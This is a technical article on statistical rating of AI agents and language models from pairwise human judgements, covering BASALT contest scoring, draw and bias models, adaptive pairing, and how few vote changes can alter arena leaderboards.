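Resampling can't detect a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for large houses, because every random draw of judges will have it. The intervals may then be very narrow around the wrong ranking.

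### A term for the side

Resampling makes the intervals more honest but leaves the ratings as they are. If organisers know how a bias works, they can include it in the model. For a preference for the left or right video, they need one extra number, *h*:

$$P(i \text{ on the left beats } j) = F(u_i-u_j+h)$$

If judges choose the left video 55% of the time when the agents are equal, *h* is 0.20. The same *h* raises a stronger left-hand agent's chance of winning from 90% to only about 92%. Fang and colleagues note that sports statisticians use the same kind of term for home advantage.

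To estimate *h*, the organisers must record which side each agent was on, and the agents must change sides often enough. If one agent is always on the left, the model can't easily separate that agent's skill from any preference judges have for the left.

SciArena's published totals are rare evidence of how much answer order affects votes. Voters chose answer A 9,107 times and answer B 9,392 times. If the site placed the models at random, voters preferred the second answer 50.8% of the time, which is slightly more than chance would explain and equivalent to about five Elo points. The effect may be stronger when people watch two long videos than when they read two answers.

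Zhao and colleagues also add terms for features of style, such as the length of an answer. A Minecraft contest could do the same for the length of a video or the size of a house. But size may be part of what makes a house good, in which case the term would remove real quality from the ratings along with the bias.

### Three ways to count a draw

Most arenas count a draw as half a win for each side. SciArena does this by duplicating every vote, then counting half of the tied votes as wins for the first model and half as wins for the second. Anyone who uses this method should resample the votes before duplicating them, because the usual error formula would count the copies as independent votes.

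Half-wins are simple, but the model behind them doesn't predict any draws. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two alternatives. In the Rao–Kupper model, a judge calls a draw when the difference seems smaller than a threshold η:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = F(u_i-u_j-\eta), \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = F(u_j-u_i-\eta)$$

The remaining probability belongs to the draw. TrueSkill's draw margin works in the same way, with a bell curve instead of *F*. In the Davidson model, the chances of the three outcomes are in the proportions

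$$i \text{ wins} : j \text{ wins} : \text{draw} \;=\; e^{u_i} : e^{u_j} : \nu\, e^{(u_i+u_j)/2}$$

where ν sets how common draws are. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains the main difference. The Davidson model separates the question of whether there is a winner from the question of who it is, and decisive votes follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. In the Rao–Kupper model, the threshold affects both.

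Suppose A and B meet 100 times, and A wins 15 matches, B wins 5 and 80 are draws. Counting each draw as half a win for each side gives A a rating lead of 0.20. The Rao–Kupper model gives 0.60 and the Davidson model 1.10. These numbers aren't on quite the same scale, but a reader still can't interpret a rating gap without knowing how the method treats draws.

How draws are handled affects the order of the agents less than the gaps between their ratings. The Davidson fit matches each agent's wins plus half its draws, so if all agents meet equally often, it ranks them exactly as counting draws as half-wins does. The choice matters more when schedules are uneven. The Rao–Kupper model seems the natural choice if judges call draws because they can't see a difference, but the Davidson model may suit BASALT better if some judges simply avoid choosing.

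In both models, the chance of a draw depends only on the gap in skill between the agents, not on how good they are. This is wrong for chess, where strong players draw more often. Dangauthier and colleagues gave each player a separate draw margin, which made their model fit the chess results much better. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) develops a rating system that lets the chance of a draw depend on the players' strengths, and applies it to correspondence chess.

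In Minecraft, the pattern is probably the opposite, because two weak agents often both achieve nothing. A model could estimate this if the contest had draws between agents of many different abilities. It would be easier to let judges mark such draws as "both bad", as LMArena does. On SciArena, about a quarter of the votes without a winner were "both bad" votes.

### A term for each judge

A judge who votes carelessly should have less influence than one who watches both videos to the end. One way to arrange this is to give each judge *k* a sensitivity *a*ₖ:

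$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = F\big(a_k\,(u_i-u_j)\big)$$

The average sensitivity is fixed at 1. If A's rating is 1.10 higher than B's, a judge with average sensitivity picks A 75% of the time, one with a sensitivity of 0.5 picks A 63% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 0 chooses at random. A negative sensitivity means the judge tends to prefer the agents that others consider worse.

Estimating a judge's sensitivity requires many votes from that judge, on agents that other judges have also seen. BASALT's ten busiest workers gave about 100 votes or more each, enough for a rough estimate. The other 55 averaged fewer than 40 across four tasks, so the model should keep their sensitivities close to the average unless their votes clearly show otherwise. An arena with fewer than three votes per user can't estimate sensitivities at all. Chiang and colleagues instead test whether a user's votes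 look like earlier votes on the same pairs of models, which can at least catch someone who casts many very unusual votes.

The model may wrongly treat unusual taste as carelessness. If one judge prefers a plain cottage while everyone else votes for a tower, the model may give that judge's votes little weight or even count them in the tower's favour.

A mixture model avoids this by assuming several groups of judges, each with its own set of ratings. One group might prefer towers and another cottages. Separating the groups reliably requires judges who each vote on many of the same kinds of choice. Fang and colleagues call mixture models notoriously difficult to analyse, and say that much of the statistical theory for differences between judges is still missing.

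For now, organisers should probably use the simpler ratings for the official result and judge terms as a check. If adding judge terms makes two agents swap places in the ranking, organisers can read the written justifications of the judges whose votes now count for less, and find out whether those judges were careless or just wanted something different.

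## Choosing pairs, combining tasks and naming a winner

Organisers have to decide which agents to compare and when to stop collecting votes before a rating model can produce a leaderboard. They then have to combine the results from different tasks and deal with near-ties. In BASALT 2021, one detail of the rule for combining tasks determined the winner.

### Matches worth judging

Judging a match between an expert human and an agent that acts at random is nearly a waste of time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information a vote gives about the gap between two agents is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the favourite's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0475 for one that the favourite wins 95% of the time, so one vote on the even match gives about as much information as five on the other.

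Adaptive pairing uses the votes so far to choose the next match. In 2022, according to Milani and colleagues, the website used current TrueSkill ratings to choose the videos that should reduce uncertainty the most. This tends to favour agents with similar ratings and agents with few votes. The 2021 proposal had much the same plan and budgeted about $100 per submission for judging. The 2022 contest cost about $870 per entrant, so organisers have a strong incentive not to waste votes.

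Adaptive pairing seems to help most when votes are scarce. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, found that Bradley–Terry ratings from random pairs became much worse when there were few votes. Their best method was a version of the Swiss tournament, which matches entrants with similar records, and it chose pairs based on how much information they were expected to provide.

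Organisers who mainly want to find the winner can go further and devote most of the judging to the leaders. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulations of a large translation contest. In one method, judges see every system during a warm-up, after which systems are picked with a probability proportional to 1/rank. With 17 entrants, the leader would then get 29% of the judging and the last entrant 1.7%, compared with 5.9% each under an equal split. In the simulations, dynamic allocation ranked the top systems more accurately for the same money. WMT plans to do something similar in 2026 by showing annotators the weaker systems less and less.

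The entrants at the bottom get little feedback. Judges may also happen to see them on harder seeds. If judges score one agent on ten seeds and another on only the first four, and those four are hard, the second agent's average will be too low. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by estimating each item's difficulty and predicting the missing scores. BASALT avoided most of the problem by always showing judges two agents on the same seed.

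### Ratings that look too reliable

Schools and exam boards have used adaptive pairing for years, in a method called comparative judgement. Examiners compare essays two at a time, and software turns their choices into a scale and calculates its reliability coefficient. Studies with adaptive pairing often reported very high reliability.

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that the coefficient could exceed 0.8 even when the votes were random. A likely reason is that adaptive pairing preserves the effect of early luck. If all the essays are equally good, one may still win its first three comparisons by chance. The software then pairs it with other lucky essays. It wins about half of these comparisons, which is what the model predicts for a strong essay against strong opponents, so its rating stays high. It would also have won about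 half of its comparisons against unlucky essays, but its rating would then have fallen.

The same thing happened with real essays. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, ran an adaptive study that gave a reliability of 0.97. When judges compared every essay in a subset with every other, the figure was 0.82. A separate study without adaptive pairing gave only 0.70, yet its scale agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, so the adaptive study's much higher apparent reliability did not come with greater validity.

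In response to these findings, one company, Digital Assess, made its pairing less adaptive, and the largest platform, No More Marking, stopped investigating adaptive schemes, according to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024). That paper also warns that the bias can affect the order of the items as well as the coefficient. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes the dispute and the changes one software team made in response.

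BASALT was probably less vulnerable. Its 2022 pairing turned out fairly even, and TrueSkill's starting values keep a few lucky wins from raising a rating too much. But TrueSkill treats a draw as good evidence that two agents are equally skilled, whereas Milani and colleagues considered draws uninformative and collected extra votes for the pen and house tasks because those tasks produced so many draws. TrueSkill may therefore have calculated low uncertainty for some ratings that the organisers still considered unsettled.

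A simple safeguard would be to choose perhaps one match in five at random and fit trial ratings without the votes from those matches. If the trial ratings predict those votes much worse than they should, the ratings are less reliable than they look.

### When pairing changes the order

More votes will eventually correct for early luck, but they don't help if the rating model is wrong. For example, no single scale fits three agents' true win rates if A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 80% of the time. This could happen if A handles C's style of building badly.

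| Matches between A and B | Matches of each against C | A's wins | B's wins | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 115 | 125 | B |
| 400 | 100 | 280 | 260 | A |

A and B play the same schedule in each row, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the higher rating to whichever wins more. A comes first if adaptive pairing concentrates on the close match between A and B, but B comes first with equal pairing. Multiplying all the numbers by a thousand would not change the order in either case.

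*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language-model arenas. It proposes dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the software would choose that pair. In the example, a vote between A and B would then count a quarter as much as the others, and B would come first under both schedules. The organisers, rather than the pairing software, would decide how much each opponent counts. This wouldn't prove that B is better, since A wins when they meet.

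For this to work, the software must record the probabilities and give every pair some chance of meeting. If it always picks the single most informative pair, every other pair has a probability of 0, which can't be used as a divisor. Rarely chosen pairs also get very large weights, which makes the ratings noisier. Sargent and colleagues reduce the noise by adding a language model's predictions of the votes and using the human votes to correct the model's bias. In their synthetic experiments, this cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. But they prove that people must keep judging some randomly chosen pairs unless the model predicts their votes perfectly.

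### When to stop voting

In 2021 Shah and colleagues collected votes until the ranking was "reasonably stable". A ranking can stay the same for a while by chance, and organisers who follow this rule are more likely to stop then than at other times. Late votes also move the ratings less than early ones, so some stability is guaranteed even if the leading agent is ahead only because its videos happened to show it doing well.

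Checking a ranking repeatedly as results come in greatly increases the chance of error. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models on a benchmark and checked the ranking 200 times. Ordinary rank intervals, meant to be wrong 5% of the time, were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs. BASALT's organisers didn't use a formal test to decide when to stop, so these percentages don't apply directly, but the same kind of error is possible.

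Organisers who want to keep checking the results need a stricter test. Khosravi and Huo use one in which an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that one model will outscore another. If the first model isn't really better, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. Testing many pairs at once requires a higher target. Their method only works when every entrant faces the same items, so it doesn't suit BASALT's votes, but they cite a similar one for pairwise comparisons.

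A test that allows continuous checking is stricter than an ordinary test but can separate nearly as many pairs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, of nine pairs of neighbours on one benchmark leaderboard, the ordinary test failed to separate four and the stricter test failed to separate five.

Fixing the number of votes in advance is simpler. Voting can also stop once the uncertainty of the ratings falls below a preset limit. *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement* (Gürel, Şahin and colleagues, 2025) tried limits of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. This kind of rule is safer than waiting for a stable order because it depends on how precise the ratings are, not on who is ahead. But it relies on the model's estimate of uncertainty, which may be too low if many votes are based on the same videos.

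### BASALT's rule for combining tasks

BASALT gives each agent a separate TrueSkill rating for each of the four tasks. If agent *i* has the rating *x*ᵢₜ in task *t*, its final score is

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{t=1}^{4}\frac{x_{it}-\mu_t}{\max(\sigma_t,\,1)}$$

Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the entrants' ratings in that task. They differ from TrueSkill's own μ and σ, which describe one agent. Subtracting the mean puts the average entrant at 0. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents a task with widely spread ratings from deciding the whole contest.

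The floor of 1 keeps small rating differences from counting as much as large ones when all the agents perform about equally on a task. Suppose three agents have ratings of 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2. The standard deviation is 0.1, so without the floor they would score −1, 0 and 1, the same as if their ratings had been 10, 20 and 30, even though the differences are almost certainly noise. With the floor, they score −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

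The minimum lead of one point is arbitrary, though, because its strictness depends on the rating scale. On Xbox Live's scale, an agent that leads by one point has about a 57% chance of performing better in a single match, if draws are impossible. It would make more sense to set the minimum according to how uncertain the ratings are.

### Who won in 2021?

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks, and the organisers' baseline brought the total to eleven entries. The table shows the top four. Its last two columns show the result recalculated from the published scores, first by averaging each team's rank in the four tasks (tied entries share a rank) and then by removing the floor.

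| Team | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Official score | Average rank | Score without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | 5.1 | 0.48 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 2.75 | 0.85 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 4.75 | 0.65 |

KAIROS won because of its score in the waterfall task. Its scores in the other three tasks add up to slightly less than zero. The team obsidian came first or second in every task but never led by much. Under either of the other two rules, obsidian would have won easily and KAIROS would have finished fourth.

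The official rule rewards a large lead in a task where the agents differ a lot. The floor made no practical difference to the waterfall scores, whose standard deviation is about 1. The standard deviations are smaller in the other tasks (0.55 for caves, 0.75 for pens and 0.09 for houses), so the floor left those scores closer together and gave them less influence on the total.

Averaging ranks rewards placing near the top in every task, regardless of the margin. KAIROS would still have placed first for its waterfalls if it had scored 0.22 instead of 2.81. Ranks also bring back the problem that the floor was meant to solve. All eleven house scores lie between −0.12 and 0.18, but ranking spreads them from first to last. KAIROS shares ninth place for its houses, only 0.24 points behind the leader.

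Removing the floor has the same drawback, since it multiplies every house score by about eleven. Yet Shah and colleagues described a rule without the floor in their proposal before the contest. They were right to add the floor, because the house results gave almost no evidence of who was better. But adding it changed the winner, so organisers should settle such details before they see any votes.

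Which rule is fairest depends on what the contest is for. The organisers hoped that counting all four tasks would encourage general methods over solutions hand-built for each task. That aim favours obsidian, which trained its agents with the same algorithm for every task, whereas KAIROS combined learned skills with ones a human expert had programmed. But the organisers also wanted large differences to count, which favours KAIROS, because its lead at waterfalls was by far the largest in the contest.

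### A lead of 0.06

TrueSkill's estimated deviation for a typical entry in one task was around 0.7, and dividing by at least 1 can't increase this. If the errors in the four tasks are independent, the error in their average is at most about 0.7/√4, or 0.35, and the error in the difference between two teams is at most about 0.35 × √2, or 0.5. KAIROS beat obsidian by 0.06. With an error of 0.5, that margin gives about a 55% chance that KAIROS was really the better team on this measure.

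The figure of 0.7 is probably too high for some tasks. The house ratings are very unlikely to have ended up so close together if each had an independent error of that size, although the many draws may have kept them close. But the deviation would have to be about 0.04 per task for a lead of 0.06 to be convincing. Other errors would raise the figure, since TrueSkill doesn't account for luck in videos that several judges see, and a contractor who likes one team's style may favour it in all four tasks.

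Shah and colleagues accept that another evaluation might put the top three in a different order, but they consider the gap between these three and the rest large. Third and fourth place are 0.50 apart, which is much more than 0.06 but only about one standard error on the cautious estimate. The best-supported result is for a single task, waterfalls, where KAIROS led obsidian by 2.6 points and the error in the difference is at most about 1.

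The public online ranking was even less certain. It had too few votes and differed completely from the final ranking. The organisers hardly needed it to choose finalists because there were only ten complete entries, but in a larger contest it could have kept the best agent out of the final. It did harm this competition, because teams were using it to check whether their changes had worked. Shah and colleagues recommend that future organisers either make such a leaderboard accurate or remove it.

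### Shared places and run-offs

A leaderboard can show near-ties by giving each agent a range of possible ranks, as Arena's does. In the method that Khosravi and Huo describe, an agent's best possible rank is one more than the number of agents that are clearly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of agents minus the number that are clearly worse than it.

For BASALT 2021, a gap of 1 point, which is two standard errors on the cautious estimate, is a reasonable threshold for calling one team clearly better than another. By that threshold, KAIROS and obsidian are clearly better than only the bottom two teams, so each could rank anywhere from first to ninth. NotYourRL could rank anywhere from first to tenth, and mina could hold any of the eleven places. Better estimates of the noise would probably narrow these ranges, but guaranteeing that the ranges hold for all eleven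 teams at once would widen them.

Such wide ranges also occur in much larger evaluations. On Arena's leaderboard for mathematics in October 2026, the top model could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th, according to Sargent and colleagues.

Organisers can also group agents. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports on a contest between programs that turn data into sentences. The organisers used TrueSkill to sort the entries into clusters whose ranks differed significantly, and gave each entry the range of ranks it occupied in at least 95% of cases. They published separate results for quality and naturalness, so they didn't need a rule for combining the two. The crowd work cost only $314, partly because sentences take much less time to judge than videos.

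Agents are hard to group because A may be too close to B to separate, and B too close to C, while A is clearly better than C. Khosravi and Huo solve this by sorting agents into tiers. An agent goes in the second tier if at least one agent is clearly better than it, and in the third if an agent clearly better than it is itself clearly worse than another. With the 1-point threshold, BASALT 2021 would have had nine entries in the first tier, including the baseline, and two in the second. These tiers summarise the overall scores fairly but are no use for awarding prizes.

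A run-off can help if several agents are close at the top. The organisers would run the leaders on new seeds, fix the number of votes in advance and count only the new votes, because some leaders probably owe their position to luck in the first round. But a run-off between two nearly equal agents is expensive. If one would win 55% of the votes that aren't draws, organisers would need about 780 such votes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. At the draw rate Milani and colleagues give for 2021, that means about 3,900 votes on one pair of agents, more than the whole 2022 contest collected. Letting the two teams share the prize would be cheaper and fairer.

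GoUp clearly won in 2022, but UniTeam, which received $4,000 for second place, finished only 0.07 points ahead of voggite, which received $3,000 for third. Splitting the $7,000 equally between them would have been reasonable.

### Comparing one year with another

Scores from different years can't be compared directly, because each depends on the other entrants that year. GoUp's 0.73 in 2022 therefore doesn't show that it was better than KAIROS, which scored 0.67 in 2021. The mean and standard deviation used for the 2022 scores also seem to include two expert humans and a random agent, which changes the scale again.

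Comparing scores between years can be misleading. The baseline's score fell from −0.21 in 2021 to −0.32 in 2022, although the 2022 version started from OpenAI's VPT model and was probably much better. Its score could still fall because its rivals had also improved and two experts had joined the pool.

Organisers need common entrants to put two years' ratings on one scale. They could show judges new agents next to recordings of old ones on the same seeds, then fit all the ratings together. One common entrant isn't enough, because any error in its rating would shift every comparison between the years. Four would halve that error if their errors are independent. The common entrants should also be close in ability to the new agents, because a human expert who wins nearly every match adds little information about how far behind the others are.

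Milani and colleagues have made this possible for BASALT by publishing recordings of all 17 entrants from 2022 and software for adding new agents to the comparisons. Collecting about 90 votes on a new agent in each of the four tasks would cost roughly $1,750 at the 2022 price per valid answer. Part of that money should go toward repeating old matches, because judges' tastes may have changed since 2022.

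## Whether the ranking survives small changes

When two agents have close ratings, a few votes can decide which ranks first. BASALT collected too few votes to show whether a larger contest would avoid this. Language-model arenas have tens of thousands of votes, so researchers have tested their rankings by changing a few and refitting the ratings.

### Removing a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

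1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Estimate how much the removal of each vote would change the gap between the leader and a rival.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the model again and check whether the order has changed.

The last step ensures that every reported change is real. But the search can miss smaller sets of votes, so the true minimum may be lower than reported.

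Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model. One user had asked how to write installable Python classes, and the other had asked for C++ projects for a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it strongly favoured the losing answer both times.

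Surprising defeats like these affect a rating more than ordinary ones. If a model loses a match that the ratings gave it a 95% chance of winning, it falls 0.95 wins short of its expected total. Losing to an equally rated model leaves it 0.5 short. One careless vote can therefore shift a rating almost twice as much in a very uneven match as in a close one.

Lower places were just as fragile. Removing three votes changed which model came fifth, and removing one changed which came tenth.

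Removing votes at random has much less effect. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575 on Chatbot Arena, and repeated this 100 times. The top-ranked model kept its place in 77 of the 100 trials on Chatbot Arena and in every trial on the eight other datasets.

### Adding and reversing votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to adding votes, reversing them and removing whole models. They estimated how much each possible change would affect the result, then made the changes with the largest estimated effect first, stopping when the result changed or they reached a limit of 5% of the votes. They tested five sets of votes on language models and two sets of sports results.

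The table shows how many changes each team needed to replace the leader. In MT-Bench, one of the sets, the judges, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 prepared questions.

| Data | Votes or matches | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
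| Chatbot Arena, a model's votes | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Reversing a vote usually has about twice the effect of removing it, because the leader loses a win and a rival gains one. WebDev Arena is the exception, where changing the ranking took 179 removals but only 12 reversals. Huang and colleagues needed only 18 removals there, so the figure of 179 probably reflects a poor search rather than a robust ranking.

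Oyarhoseini and colleagues say in their summary that changes to fewer than 1% of comparisons can replace the leader, which is true of the largest arenas but not of MT-Bench or tennis. Adding votes was less effective. Nine extra votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena, but adding votes up to the 5% budget did not change it on MT-Bench, Vision Arena or WebDev Arena.

Thirty well-chosen reversals on Chatbot Arena barely changed the overall order. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured the change with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It fell to about 0.985, which means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Readers can therefore trust such a leaderboard to separate strong models from weak ones, even if they can't trust which model it ranks first.

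Removing a whole model changed the ranking more. Taking out the most influential model on Chatbot Arena, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, changed the rank of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. If a single rating described each model perfectly, removing a rival would only make the ratings a little noisier. A big change suggests that some models do unusually well or badly against that rival, or that their ratings depend on too few other opponents.

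### Why more votes don't protect a close lead

Suppose two agents meet *N* times and the leader wins 50.1% of the matches. Its lead is 0.2% of *N*, so removing that many votes for the leader produces a tie. This is 20 votes out of 10,000 or 2,000 out of a million. The share of votes that must be removed depends only on how close the agents are.

More votes do make it easier to tell whether a small lead is real. By chance alone, the difference between two equal agents' wins has a standard deviation of √*N*, so a lead becomes convincing at the usual 95% level when it exceeds about 1.96√*N*:

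| Votes on the pair | Smallest convincing lead, in votes | Share of votes whose removal erases it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 196 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,960 | 0.2% |

A lead can therefore be statistically convincing and still depend on 0.2% of the votes, so a low percentage in a removal test is no reason to reject a ranking from a very large arena. The number of votes removed is more informative. The two versions of GPT-4 were effectively tied, because chance alone would easily produce a two-vote lead between models with hundreds or thousands of matches each.

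Arenas give models a shared rank when their confidence intervals overlap. Huang and colleagues found that these shared ranks were usually harder to change, but removing 29 votes still changed the group in first place on Chatbot Arena. Some models will fall close to any cut-off, so a small change in the votes can move them across it.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models had to overtake the other by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. For 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, they report that 19 removals were enough. That is surprisingly few, because for two models with the average of about 1,800 votes each, 19 removals would produce only about a quarter of the necessary gap. Either these models had far fewer votes or their intervals were unusually narrow.

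Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench did better because it used skilled judges and carefully chosen questions. That may have helped, but a simpler explanation for part of the difference is that MT-Bench had only six models. Each took part in about a third of the votes, compared with about 3% for the average model on Chatbot Arena. Measuring changes as a percentage of all votes therefore makes Chatbot Arena look worse.

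The leader is also harder to change when the gap between the top models is larger. When Huang and colleagues took the second-placed model out of the Chatbot Arena data, they had to remove 38 votes instead of two to change the leader. Without the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63. That is only 0.1% of all the votes, but about 3.5% of the leader's votes if it had an average number. The equivalent figure for MT-Bench is about 8%.

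### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Sometimes no ranking is right, however much evidence there is. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If each pair meets 100 times, every agent wins 100 of its 200 matches, 60 against one opponent and 40 against the other, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same rating. It therefore predicts a 50% chance for every pair, which is off by ten percentage points. More votes would reduce the uncertainty in the ratings but would not correct this error.

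Even the tie depends on how often each pair meets. If A and B meet 300 times and the other pairs still meet 100 times, A comes first, C second and B last. The model then gives A a 53% chance of beating C, although A wins only 40% of those matches. The winner also depends on who enters. If any agent withdraws, one of the remaining two beats the other 60% of the time.

Cycles can come from the agents, if each has a weakness that only one rival exposes, but they can also come from judges who are perfectly consistent. For example, the votes would form exactly the cycle above if 20% of judges ranked the agents A, B, C, another 20% ranked them B, C, A, another 20% ranked them C, A, B, and the rest voted at random.

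There seem to be no reliable figures for how often judges' preferences among AI agents form a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Counting the cycles in recorded votes would overestimate this, because three equally good agents will form a cycle by chance a quarter of the time if each pair is compared once. Detecting a real 60% preference takes nearly 200 votes on a pair, but the 57,477 votes on Chatbot Arena average only 29 per pair. Fang and colleagues mention statistical tests of whether a whole set of comparisons fits a single order, which are more practical than checking one cycle at a time.

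Voting theory offers other ways to rank the agents, such as the Borda count. For pairwise votes, it averages an agent's win rates against all its opponents, giving each opponent equal weight. It puts all three agents in the example at 50%, even if A and B meet more often than the other pairs do. Fang and colleagues describe such counting methods as quick and robust, but point out that they don't use indirect comparisons. These methods are therefore a poor choice when many pairs have few votes or none.

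Other rules choose the Condorcet winner, the agent that wins a majority of votes against each of the others. A cycle has no such agent, so some of these rules ignore the narrowest majority. If C beat A only 55% of the time, they would ignore that result and rank the agents A, B, C. When all three majorities are 60%, these rules can't separate the agents either. Organisers should then declare a tie and publish the win rates for each pair so readers can see the cycle.

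### One average for two groups of judges

A ranking can also fit every pairwise result and still misrepresent the judges. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of users rank the models from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In a second population, users are divided equally among ten rankings, chosen so that the majority for every pair is the same as in the first, so the ranking from *a* to *f* fits both.

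The Bradley–Terry model gives the same result for both populations, ranking the models from *a* to *f*. If each user tries the top three, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the first try the three models they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues therefore propose a condition called local stability. The top *k* models are locally stable if there is no other model that more than 1/*k* of users prefer to all of them. In the first population, 40% of users prefer *f* to all of *a*, *b* and *c*. This is more than a third, so the condition requires *f* to be in the top three. Using data from LMArena, the researchers found that Bradley–Terry rankings can violate this condition in practice.

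Their own method comes much closer to satisfying it, but it isn't ready for a small contest. Its theoretical guarantee allows at least 16/*k* of users to prefer an outside model. With 15 entrants, *k* can't exceed 15, so 16/*k* is always more than 100% and the guarantee rules out nothing. The method did better than its guarantee in their experiments, but it needs several comparisons from each user, and more as *k* grows, whereas LMArena's users averaged fewer than three votes each.

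Whether a contest should use such a rule depends on what the ranking is for. A list that covers different tastes may be more useful to someone choosing a model. A contest with one prize can reasonably give it to the majority's favourite, as long as the organisers report how the judges split.

A divided population also makes the result depend on who is on the panel. Suppose organisers draw judges at random from the first population, and all of them vote equally often. The chance that judges who hold the minority view will outnumber the rest and reverse the whole ranking is 17% with eight judges and about 5% with 65.

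Such a division can show up in each judge's own votes, but not in the total votes for each pair. In the first population, anyone who prefers *a* to *b* also prefers *c* to *d*, while in the second the two preferences are less closely linked.

### Private tests and unequal sampling

Model owners can also influence a ranking through what they enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* audited Chatbot Arena using data on about two million votes and 243 models. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which has models on the arena. The audit found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions on the arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten in the first three months of 2025.

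Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality, even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a standard error of *s*, the highest of *N* scores is on average

$$\text{true rating} + c_N\,s$$

where *c* is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty. The gain therefore depends on *s*, which shrinks as votes accumulate.

Most of the dispute that followed was about the size of this gain. The audit's simulations were inconsistent, showing a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena replied that the simulation had assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. With 3,000 votes on even matches, *s* is about 6 points, so the formula gives a similar gain of about 14. This is much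 less than the audit suggested, but it could still change first place when the leaders are close.

The Cohere team also submitted the same vision model twice. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, and the gap is indeed no evidence of a difference. With margins of about 20 points on each score, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But the experiment shows that luck alone can separate identical models by several places, and a company can exploit this by testing many versions.

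Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. The gap is a little over two standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. Arena reasonably argues that it is good to help companies find their best version, but the winning score will still be somewhat too high unless new votes replace the ones used to choose the winner.

It also matters whether the public can use the version that earned the score. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

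The audit's other main criticism was that Arena showed some companies' models much more often than others. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of matches, while the highest share for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. More appearances also give a model's owner more user prompts, which could help with training.

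In the audit's experiment, a small model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of its final training data. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how much human votes would change.

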